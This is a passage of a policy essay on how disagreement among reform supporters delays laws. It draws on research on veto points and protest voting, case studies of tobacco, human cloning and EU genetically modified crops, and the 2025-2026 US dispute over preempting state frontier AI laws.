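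*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) shows how passing a mild law can prevent a stricter one from passing later. In its model, one politician proposes a policy and another can veto it. Whatever they agree on becomes the status quo for the next round, when either may have lost office. Suppose higher numbers represent stricter laws, and the next election gives the deciding vote to a senator who wants 5. If the status quo is still 1, she would accept anything up to 9, because 9 is as far from 5 as 1 is. If a mild law has already moved the status quo to 4, she would accept nothing above 6.

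A mild law can also provoke a reversal. If the deciding senator after the election wants 1, he would leave a status quo of 1 alone, but he would accept complete deregulation at 0 over a law at 4 because 0 is closer to what he wants. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that a reformer who fears such a hostile alliance has another reason to hold back. But if she expects deadlock to prevent any change after the election, she should get as much as she can now. The United States has so many veto points that deadlock is likely in most years.

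People who want strong reform sometimes oppose a weaker version because they fear it will make further change less likely. In 1969 Britain's Labour government tried to restrict the votes of hereditary peers in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. Left-wing Labour members led by Michael Foot, who wanted to abolish the chamber, helped to defeat the plan because they feared that reform would make it more legitimate and longer lasting. Most hereditary peers kept their seats for another 30 years, and the House of Lords still exists. In 2009 the environmental coalition TheClean.org opposed the Waxman-Markey climate bill partly because the public might think it had solved the problem. The bill would have failed in the Senate anyway, but no stricter one has replaced it.

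By the same logic, opponents of reform can offer a small concession to delay a larger one. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote. Some historians think this delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. An AI company that supports a modest safety law might also hope to delay stronger rules. That gives the alarmed camp a reason to ask why the company supports the law, though its motive doesn't settle whether the law is worth having.

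### Votes by both extremes against the middle

Legislators at opposite extremes often vote together. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, analyzed 846 votes in the House of Representatives elected in 2018 and estimated that nearly 17% followed this pattern. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2021, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. An early example was a bill to avert a government shutdown, which became law despite opposition from Republicans and liberal Democrats. The Republicans opposed it because it didn't pay for a border wall, and the liberal Democrats because it didn't cut spending on migrant detention enough.

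The two extremes vote together against the middle often enough to distort the usual measures of ideology. These measures assume that legislators who vote together want similar things, and one ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, among the most conservative Democrats in the House. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery accounted for such votes, their estimates placed her and her closest allies as the most liberal members.

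Kirkland and Slapin found a clue to why extreme members do this. In House votes from 1977 to 2013, these members were less loyal to their party when it was in the majority. The most extreme tenth of Democrats voted with their party on 94% of final votes on bills when it was in the minority, but on 89% when it controlled the House. For the most extreme Republicans, the rate fell from 91% to 88%. Moderates became more loyal when their party took control. The spatial model predicts none of this, since it implies that an extreme member should welcome any bill that moves policy in her direction.

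An extreme member of the majority can vote against her party's bill to show voters her principles, knowing that it will pass without her. *For many ideologues in Congress voting against their party* (Slapin and Kirkland, 2017) calls this grandstanding. In 2011, some of the most conservative House Republicans voted against their own Speaker's plan to raise the federal borrowing limit, even though it cut spending by $917 billion and they should have preferred it to existing policy.

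A protest vote harms a bill only if it helps defeat it, which has rarely happened in the U.S. House. In *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, Fowler and Lewis (2026) examined House votes since 1889. They counted a protest vote when a member of the majority party opposed a bill that at least 90% of the party supported and that, judging by the member's other votes, the member preferred to the status quo. Such a vote was possible on 27% of bills, and those bills drew about three protest votes each. Protest votes changed the result only twice in that period.

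This is good evidence against the idea that holdouts regularly defeat bills on the House floor, but weaker evidence about a frontier AI law. The House passes bills by simple majority, so 11 holdouts matter much less there than in a Senate that needs 60 votes. The study's definition also excludes revolts by more than a tenth of the majority party. A Speaker who knows that a revolt will kill a bill usually keeps the bill off the floor, so the most successful holdouts may never have to vote.

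Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong avoided this last problem by asking legislators directly. Northwestern IPR's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?* (2020) describes their survey of 257 state legislators, who considered a gas tax halfway between the current rate and the one they preferred. Under the spatial model, all of them should have accepted it, but 23% refused. In their book *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), refusals in surveys of state and city officials ranged from 13% to 23%. Blocking the bill in the imaginary Senate would take 11 of the 30 strictest members, or 37%. At the refusal rates in these surveys, the bill would still get at least 63 votes, but one that started with 62 or 63 could well fail.

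Legislators who rejected compromise tended to fear punishment from voters in their own party's primary. Anderson and colleagues found that this fear was exaggerated. Most primary voters rewarded compromise, but about a third opposed the particular deal and would punish a legislator who accepted it. Fowler and Lewis found no sign that protest votes win elections, and members who cast more of them raised less money. Kirkland and Slapin did find some electoral benefit for extreme members who vote against their party. The research doesn't settle whether refusing to compromise helps legislators politically, but many seem to believe it does.

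The San Rafael Swell, a stretch of canyons in Utah, is an example of what can happen when advocates reject a compromise and wait for a stronger law. In 2000 a Republican congressman proposed to close the area to oil and gas exploration and shut some trails to off-road vehicles. The Democratic administration and local officials supported him. Some environmental groups opposed the bill because it didn't give the land full wilderness protection, and their allies in Congress added stricter amendments until the sponsor withdrew it. Congress finally protected wilderness there in 2019. The groups were right that stronger protection would come, but for almost 20 years the area had far less protection than the first bill offered. A similar wait would be much harder to justify for frontier AI, because the technology changes every few months.

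### What a single line leaves out

AI bills differ in strictness, but also in who regulates, who pays damages and whether state law survives. Suppose California's own rules have a strictness of 5, and a federal bill with a strictness of 4 would override them. For a California senator who wants strict rules, the bill tightens the rules in most of the country but loosens them at home. If she votes no, she may seem to be holding out for a perfect bill when she simply thinks this one makes her state less safe. Votes alone can't distinguish these motives, and in many of the House votes behind Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's 17%, some members at the extremes probably did prefer the status quo.

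Extra issues can also make agreement easier, because legislators can trade one for another. A senator who cares little about testing but a great deal about child safety might vote for a bill at 4 in return for a section on chatbots. The one-line model leaves out such trades, so it makes compromise look harder than it is. It also assumes that a vote takes place, which makes passing a law look easier than it is, because party leaders may never schedule one.

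The values of *p* and *c* are also guesses. Nobody knows the chance that Congress will pass a strict AI law in the next five years to within 20 percentage points, and a smaller difference than that can change the result of the calculation. The calculation is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for deciding how either of them should vote.

### How often the majority gets its way

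If these obstacles matter, majorities should often fail to get the policies they want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the outcomes of about 1,800 proposed changes in national policy. They concluded that wealthy Americans and business groups had substantial influence on government policy, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. They also found a strong advantage for the status quo. When 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

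Critics dispute the evidence behind headlines that rich people rule. Bashir (2015) used a simulation to argue that the test behind this evidence could greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually favor the same proposals, which leaves less room for unequal treatment than the headlines suggested. Gilens answered that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. In reply, Enns calculated in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison covered only 5.1% of the cases, and that equal treatment in those cases would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the total.

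Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, now maintains that the data can't support the claim that politicians ignore everyone but the rich. This dispute over income matters less for AI, because people at every income level seem to want safety rules, even if the better-off want them a little less. The 43% figure is more relevant because it doesn't depend on separating the influence of the rich from that of everyone else. It suggests that support of 80% or more in polls on AI doesn't guarantee a law.

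State governments do somewhat better at following opinion. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support for 39 policies in each state. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion, meaning that a state was more likely to adopt a policy the more its residents supported it. Yet policy matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Both can be true if, for example, states tend to adopt a policy only once support reaches 70%. Opinion then affects policy, but states where support is between 50% and 70% will usually lack a policy that most residents want.

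Policy follows the majority more often on issues that get a lot of attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and health care, describes this as a key implication of Lax and Phillips' work and finds that the democratic deficit persists in newer data. AI rules are therefore less likely to follow majority opinion as long as only 6% of voters name AI among their top two issues. A scandal or a skillful entrepreneur could improve the odds by drawing more attention to AI.

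Polls may also exaggerate how much support a real law would have. Matsusaka (2025) notes in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* that early polls on ballot measures predict the final result poorly, because voters learn about the details during the campaign. He used referendums instead of polls to measure public opinion. In 23 states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 such laws with the referendum results in their own districts. A referendum on a particular AI bill, after months of advertisements about China and lost jobs, might well produce a smaller majority than the 86% who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards.

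Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. The rate for ordinary laws is probably higher, since people are more likely to challenge a law that goes against public opinion. But when a legislator's ideology conflicted with the majority view in the district, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive seats were no more likely to side with their voters than those in safe seats, and legislators who could run again were no more likely to do so than those in their last permitted term.

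This suggests that voters get the laws they want mainly by electing people who already agree with them, and much less by threatening to remove those who don't. If the same is true of Congress, a senator who opposes AI rules on principle is unlikely to change her vote even if a poll shows that her state supports them, and supporters would do better to back a candidate who wants the rules.

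## Tobacco, human cloning and genetically modified crops

Cigarettes, human cloning and genetically modified crops each led to a long political fight in which most people wanted some kind of rule but disagreed about which. The status quo, or default rule, largely determined who benefited during the fight. American companies could keep selling cigarettes until Congress acted, while European farmers couldn't plant a new genetically modified crop until officials approved it.

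### Tobacco

In June 1997, American cigarette companies reached a settlement with state governments that were suing them over the cost of treating smokers. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, limit their advertising and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from lawsuits, which only Congress could give them.

Nearly all health advocates wanted the government to do more about smoking, but they disagreed about whether to offer the tobacco companies anything in exchange. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes the quarrel in a review of *Smoke in Their Eyes*, a book by Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined settlement negotiations with the companies because he saw a rare chance to win reforms. Stanton Glantz,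 a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the settlement was an industry ploy. He and his allies wanted to bankrupt the companies, and they trusted states and cities more than Congress. Other critics, including former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, thought Congress could pass a good law but kept asking for stronger measures and higher taxes.

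Senator John McCain turned the settlement into a bill, which his committee approved by 19 votes to 1 on 1 April 1998. It would have cost the companies about $516 billion, 40% more than the settlement, and it offered them much less protection. They had already given up their demand for broad immunity and were asking mainly for a yearly cap on what they paid in lawsuits. A week after the committee vote they withdrew their support, and they then paid for a large advertising campaign against the bill. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap. On 17 June it voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed.

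Pertschuk, himself a tobacco control advocate, concludes that the "killing blows" came from the movement's leaders, according to Publishers Weekly. He isn't neutral, since his book is also a defense of Myers, and the vote gives his theory only limited support. All but two of the 42 senators who voted no were Republicans, and they sided with the industry, not with Glantz. The advocates could have hurt the bill only indirectly, by making it harder to offer the companies enough to stay neutral. If the companies had done so, McCain might well have found three more votes. But the legal protection they would have required could have lost him some of the 43 Democrats who voted yes, so no version of the bill may have been able to pass.

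In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls this settlement a "much watered-down" version of the earlier agreement. The settlement gave the FDA no authority, and the states spent most of the money on things like potholes and budget shortfalls, as *Washington Monthly* complained.

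The advocates who rejected the 1997 deal had some reason to think the FDA would regulate cigarettes anyway. The agency had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, and a federal judge had largely upheld the claim two months before the deal. But in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the FDA needed a new law to regulate tobacco. Congress passed one only in June 2009, by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House.

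### The case for rejecting the tobacco deal

Earlier compromises had given the advocates good reason to be suspicious. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue that deals with the tobacco industry had repeatedly brought short-term gains but hindered long-term progress. A 1965 law put health warnings on cigarette packs, but it also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. The companies then used the warnings as a defense in court, arguing in effect that smokers had known the risk.

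In 1970 health advocates worked with tobacco companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters that ran the advertisements also had to carry anti-smoking messages for free. According to Glantz and colleagues, those messages influenced viewers more than the advertisements did. The messages ended when the advertisements did, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

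As a contrast, Glantz and colleagues point to the laws against smoking on flights, which advocates won without the industry's consent. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, on flights of up to six hours in 1989, and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000. But a flight ban threatens cigarette companies much less than full federal regulation would, so winning it doesn't show that the advocates could have beaten the companies on the larger bill.

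Glantz and colleagues were unhappy even with the 2009 law, which grew out of the 1997 deal and had the support of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company. The law prevents the FDA from banning cigarettes or removing all their nicotine, overrides state product standards, and gives the industry nonvoting seats on a scientific advisory committee. They argue that its supporters had settled the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and failed to ask for more after the 2008 election. But the law improves greatly on the 1997 deal by letting the FDA regulate tobacco without limiting anyone's right to sue, as the people who held out had wanted.

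The FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009, 11 years after McCain's bill failed. Smoking was killing about 443,000 Americans a year, so if an earlier law would eventually have prevented 1% of the deaths from smoking in those years, the delay led to about 49,000 deaths. Nobody knows whether a law would have prevented that many. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 25% in 1997 to 21% in 2009 without FDA regulation, partly because higher prices and state laws discouraged smoking. The FDA has also been slow to use its authority. It did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025. The deal's critics were probably wrong to think that bankruptcy was a realistic goal, but Pertschuk may also exaggerate how much the country lost.

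### Human cloning in Congress

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's body cell and placed the resulting embryo in another sheep's womb. It took 277 attempts to produce one lamb. In principle, scientists could use a cloned human embryo in two ways. Reproductive cloning would place it in a womb to produce a baby. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, would destroy the embryo by removing its stem cells, which scientists would use to study or treat disease.

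Almost everyone in American politics wanted to ban reproductive cloning. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed reproductive cloning but split 10 to 7 in favor of a four-year moratorium on research cloning (Johnson and Williams 2006, *Human Cloning*). Two of the ten who favored the moratorium had no ethical objection to the research and only wanted more time for discussion.

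Congress divided over research cloning too. In 1998, Republican senators proposed to ban both research and reproductive cloning, while the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. The Republicans' bill failed when senators voted 54 to 42 against ending debate. Nobody then tried to pass the Democrats' bill. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that the biotechnology industry officially supported it but made no effort to pass it. The industry's researchers could carry on without a law. Kennedy told the Senate that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", since nobody yet knew how to clone a person.

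That argument lost its force by early 2001, when two teams had announced that they would try. On 31 July 2001 the House voted by 265 to 162 to ban both kinds of cloning. The same day it rejected a bill to ban only reproductive cloning by 249 to 178, as Coghill reported. The vote on the full ban mostly followed members' positions on abortion, and 200 of 221 Republicans and 63 of 210 Democrats voted for it. The House passed a full ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and again rejected a narrower one.

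The Senate never voted on either bill. In June 2002, senators were about evenly divided between a full ban sponsored by the Republican Sam Brownback and the Democrat Mary Landrieu, and a narrower one from Kennedy and Feinstein. About 12 were undecided, so each bill had roughly 44 supporters, 16 short of the 60 it needed. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* describes how the two sides then disagreed over which bill to vote on last.

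Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, wanted the Senate to vote on Brownback's bill first. Brownback refused, partly because he feared that if it failed, some of its supporters would vote for the narrower ban rather than have no restriction on cloning at all. He also suggested a two-year moratorium on all human cloning, BioWorld (2002) reported, but this didn't break the deadlock.

Brownback's position made sense to people who believed a cloned embryo had the same moral status as a child. NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning*, an article in an anti-abortion newspaper, objected that the narrower bill would let scientists clone embryos for any reason and forbid only placing them in a womb. It called this "clone and kill". To these opponents, a law that allowed researchers to create embryos but not to let them be born was worse than no law. Brownback also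 had some reason to wait, because the House and President George W. Bush were on his side. Both sides said they could still reach 60 votes, but neither did.

The delay did no obvious harm. A company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never offered proof, and no scientist has confirmed such a birth. The FDA said that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, although some legal scholars doubted its authority. Congress has never passed a national ban, but as of April 2006, Johnson and Williams counted 13 states with laws against reproductive cloning. Six of those states also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey explicitly allowed it.

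### The United Nations and Britain

The same disagreement stopped an international treaty. France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning in 2001. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2017) calls the three and a half years of negotiations that followed "intense and emotionally charged". Costa Rica led a group, including the United States, that wanted to ban all human cloning, while Belgium led a group that wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning and would let each country decide about cloning for research. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005), supporters of a total ban always had more votes than their opponents, but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty.

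The two sides gave up on a treaty and voted instead on a non-binding declaration. It called on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The committee approved it on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, which meant that 44% of the UN's 191 members had voted for it.

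The delegates' speeches, summarized in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), show broad opposition to reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said that everyone considered it abhorrent and wanted to ban it. The delegates of Britain, China, Sweden and France also opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration because governments could read it as a ban on research cloning. Norway had banned both kinds at home but voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration.

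Britain banned reproductive cloning 19 days after a court ruling left it legal by accident. On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the country's embryo law didn't cover cloned embryos. The government wrote a short bill that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The bill became law on 4 December.

The British disagreed about research cloning too, and an anti-abortion group had brought the court case to try to stop it. But the House of Commons had already voted by 366 to 174 in December 2000 to widen the purposes of embryo research, and a regulator was in place to license it. Opponents of research cloning couldn't use the ban on reproductive cloning to reopen that question, because the government had a large majority and controlled the timetable. Brownback and Daschle could each prevent a vote in the Senate, but nobody in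 the House of Commons had comparable power. Britain banned reproductive cloning without the same delay despite this disagreement, so disagreement over research can't fully explain America's failure to do so.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified crop by changing a plant's DNA, for example to help it resist insects. In the European Union (EU), nobody may sell or plant one without approval. Under the procedure in force since 2003, a scientific agency first assesses the crop's safety. Experts from the national governments then vote on it, and if they can't decide, more senior government representatives vote. If they can't decide either, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can approve the crop itself.

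Approving or rejecting a genetically modified crop requires a qualified majority of EU member states' votes, and larger countries have more votes. In 1999 the 15 members had 87 votes in total, and a qualified majority was 62 (Smart, Blum and Wesseler 2015, *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*). Any group with 26 votes could therefore prevent a qualified majority. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and on tracing crops through the food supply.

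No law created this moratorium, and its existence was in doubt at first. edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* describes the confusion after the June meeting, when the German minister said every government opposed new approvals under the existing rules. After approving a crop in 1998, the EU didn't approve another until 2004.

The moratorium lasted because the Commission chose not to overrule so many opposing governments. It had the power to approve a crop when governments couldn't agree, and it had used that power before. While approvals were stalled, the EU wrote new rules for these crops despite the division among governments, and adopted them between 2001 and 2003. Tiberghien and Papic (2006), in *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, describe the rules' labeling and tracing requirements as the strictest in the world.

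The new rules didn't produce agreement. In December 2003 the governments' experts voted on Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet corn. Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* lists six countries in favor, six against and three abstaining. Using the voting weights in Smart and colleagues, that was 33 votes for, 29 against and 25 abstentions. Even if the three abstaining countries had voted yes, approval would have been four votes short.

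Ministers also failed to agree, and on 19 May 2004 the Commission itself approved the corn, as Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends*. The governments were just as divided as before. Their deadlock had kept new crops out while the Commission held back, but once the Commission was willing to act, the same deadlock allowed it to approve them.

Smart and colleagues studied 118 votes on genetically modified crops between 2003 and 2015. National experts reached a qualified majority once, and the more senior representatives never did. The country voting explained the results much better than the type of crop or its intended use. Austria always voted no at the senior level and the Netherlands always voted yes. This suggests that more evidence about a particular crop would have changed few votes.

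EU governments could agree to let each country decide for itself. In June 2005 the European Commission asked them to lift bans that five countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. Ministers from 22 of the 25 members refused, their first agreement on the subject since 1998, according to LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*. The following year the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina over its delays in approving crops.

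In 2015 the EU let each country ban the planting of approved genetically modified crops on its territory, and within months 17 countries and parts of two others had done so. Smart and colleagues doubted that this would end the deadlock over approvals. The early evidence supports them. After a vote in January 2017, CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* still called "no opinion" the customary outcome. By 2015 the EU had approved 61 genetically modified crops for import and processing but only one for planting, while the United States had approved 115 for planting.

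### The new law on edited crops

Newer techniques let scientists make small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA or add genes from closely related plants. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the rules for genetically modified ones, which exposed them to the same deadlock. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023. National governments approved the final text on 21 April 2026 and the European Parliament on 17 June.

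The law divides these crops into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Developers will only have to show that a plant qualifies and won't need the full approval required for genetically modified crops. Seed bags will need a label, but food from the plants won't. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, as well as any that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. These plants will still need full approval, and countries may still ban their cultivation.

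The law came into force on 16 July 2026, but edited crops remain under the old rules until it applies on 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. A majority of governments agreed to remove the least controversial plants from the procedure that kept ending in deadlock. They didn't have to settle their argument about genetic modification to do so.

### Who gains from a deadlock

| | Tobacco | Human cloning | Genetically modified crops |
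|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Companies may sell cigarettes | Private researchers may clone embryos, unless a state forbids it | Nobody may sell or plant a crop without approval |
| Whom deadlock favored | The industry | Researchers | Opponents of the crops, until the Commission began approving them |
| Harm from delay | Large and steady | None confirmed | Disputed, mainly lost benefits |
| What ended the deadlock | A new government and the largest company's support | Nothing in Congress; a weak declaration at the UN | Approvals by the Commission, national bans and a separate law for edited crops |

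The default rule decides whom a deadlock favors. An American cigarette company and a European opponent of modified crops could both win by preventing a decision, although one wanted less regulation and the other more. In the United States, a company may generally release a frontier AI model unless a law forbids it, so deadlock in Congress favors developers, though they must still follow state laws. A licensing law would reverse this, because disagreement within a commission that had to approve each new model could stop a release that most members considered safe. This gives people in the dismissive camp a reason to oppose licenses even if the safety standard looks easy to meet, and gives some in the alarmed camp a reason to want them.

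The default outcome may also depend on who makes the final decision. European governments failed to agree on genetically modified crops in much the same way before and after 2004, but the outcome changed because the Commission acted differently. The effect of an AI licensing law would therefore depend partly on what happens to an application when the regulators can't decide.

Larger or faster harm did not reliably lead to faster regulation. Congress left tobacco to the states and the courts while smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans each year, yet Britain banned reproductive cloning before anyone had been harmed. Smoking deaths are spread across the country and come decades after the first cigarette, so there is no single event that politicians have to respond to. The British court ruling, by contrast, created a sudden gap in the law. A dramatic AI accident may push Congress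 into action, but the history of tobacco suggests that steady harm can continue for a long time without doing so.

None of these deadlocks ended because one side persuaded the other. Democrats gained control of Congress and the White House before the 2009 tobacco law, and European countries agreed to follow different policies on planting modified crops. Letting countries follow different policies works less well when harm crosses borders. A French ban can keep modified corn out of French fields, but a French ban on an AI system couldn't protect French hospitals from a cyberattack by that system if another country allowed it.

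### The trouble with choosing delayed cases

These disputes are well known partly because they lasted so long, which makes them poor evidence about how often division causes delay. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed laws on new technologies, supporters of regulation are divided over 80 and united over 20. Half the laws in each group take more than ten years to pass, so division makes no difference to the chance of delay. But a researcher who studied only the 50 delayed laws would find division in 40 of them and could easily mistake it for the cause.

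To learn whether division matters, the researcher would also have to look at laws that passed quickly. Britain's cloning ban is one, and it passed despite deep division over research. The American tobacco law of 2009 took years, but it passed by a wide margin while Glantz and his allies still objected to it. The smoking bans on flights suggest that unity helps, since Glantz and colleagues credit them to a united public health movement. A fair test would need dozens of such laws, chosen before anyone knew how long they took.

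Three cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The tobacco industry was rich and had a great deal to lose, cloning became tied to abortion, and European crop approvals required an unusually large majority. Each of these could explain much of the delay in its own case, even if the people who wanted rules had been united. The causes are hard to separate in climate policy too, because industry pressure and party conflict developed together.

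A single case can still show how division blocks a rule, if the people involved left a record of what they did and why. The record is best for cloning. There was a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, almost every senator claimed to want such a ban, and Brownback said he was refusing a vote because his allies might accept the narrower bill. If scientists had had no use for cloned embryos in research, Congress would very probably have banned reproductive cloning. Tobacco is weaker evidence, because even a united health movement would have faced the companies' advertising and 40 hostile Republicans.

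## The dispute over federal frontier AI law in the United States, 2025 and 2026

People who wanted rules for frontier AI were divided mainly over preemption. Nearly all of them wanted federal regulation, but they disagreed about how many state laws to give up for it. The reasons for this division are easier to see than in most disputes because members of Congress, lobbyists and their critics published their reasoning as they argued.

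### From the moratorium to the state laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws. The opposition was less solid than that vote suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had promoted the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But the ban was hard to defend because it offered its opponents nothing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the AI law researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) writes that it would have overridden state laws aimed at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

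States continued to pass their own laws. California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December. In 2026 Illinois approved an act that adds outside audits. Bullock considers these laws an important start but thinks states lack the staff and expertise to enforce anything ambitious. A company can satisfy California's law with a document that covers the required headings but reveals little, and he cites xAI's cursory safety plan as an example. In Illinois, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the act sets only vague standards for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them as little trouble as possible.

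Supporters of preemption tried again that winter. House leaders wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the version Congress passed in December left it out. The AI provisions that did pass concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress, and after two defeats they needed to offer something in return.

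### Why the coalition could not agree on a bill

The coalition that defeated the moratorium included groups worried about children, jobs, consumer protection, states' rights and catastrophic risk. In the months after the vote, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that this breadth was misleading. Child safety groups and labor unions could easily agree to oppose a moratorium because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea", he wrote, but they had much less reason to support one another's ideas. A union worried about layoffs gains little from backing a frontier safety bill when it could campaign for a bill on layoffs.

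Suppose 20 senators care most about frontier safety, 20 about children and 20 about jobs, while the other 40 want as little AI regulation as possible. A moratorium threatens the state laws that each of the first three groups wants, so it loses by 60 votes to 40. A sponsor then offers federal rules on frontier safety in exchange for the same preemption. The senators who care most about frontier safety may now gain more than they lose, but their 40 allies still lose their state laws and get no federal rules in return. The bill can reach 60 votes only if all 40 opponents of regulation accept the safety rules. A bill with rules on all three subjects and no preemption would need the votes of all three groups to reach 60, so any one of them could withhold its votes to demand more.

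Leicht recommended the first kind of deal. He wanted safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption before the 2026 midterm elections in return for strong but narrow rules on frontier models. Voters cared more about jobs and children than about catastrophe, so he expected frontier safety to lose influence as AI became a bigger issue. For example, he doubted that child safety groups would fight to keep a clause on frontier testing in a child safety bill if a company offered to drop its opposition to the bill once sponsors removed the clause.

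He also predicted that neither a frightening incident nor a popular movement would do much for frontier safety. Events have since gone against this prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited the announcement as her reason for joining a Republican on the kind of bill Leicht had wanted.

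### The June draft

The Republican was Jay Obernolte of California, who had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. In early June 2026 he and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. It covered much more than catastrophic risk, including AI in schools and labor market data.

The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, report safety incidents and pay for regular outside audits. It gave most of the oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million.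 CAISI would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to judge whether each developer was doing enough about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

In exchange, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national ones, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The office named only two laws, both from California, that would lose force with no equivalent federal duty to replace them. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other requires them to watermark AI-generated media. State laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force, along with general laws on privacy, civil rights and product liability.

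Bullock thinks the clause would have reached much further. Courts usually judge a state law by what it does rather than what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which the state had no power to do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children could be struck down if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock was nearly certain that the draft would override a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Child safety groups therefore had good reason to oppose the draft, even though most of it had nothing to do with child safety.

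### Why safety groups rejected it

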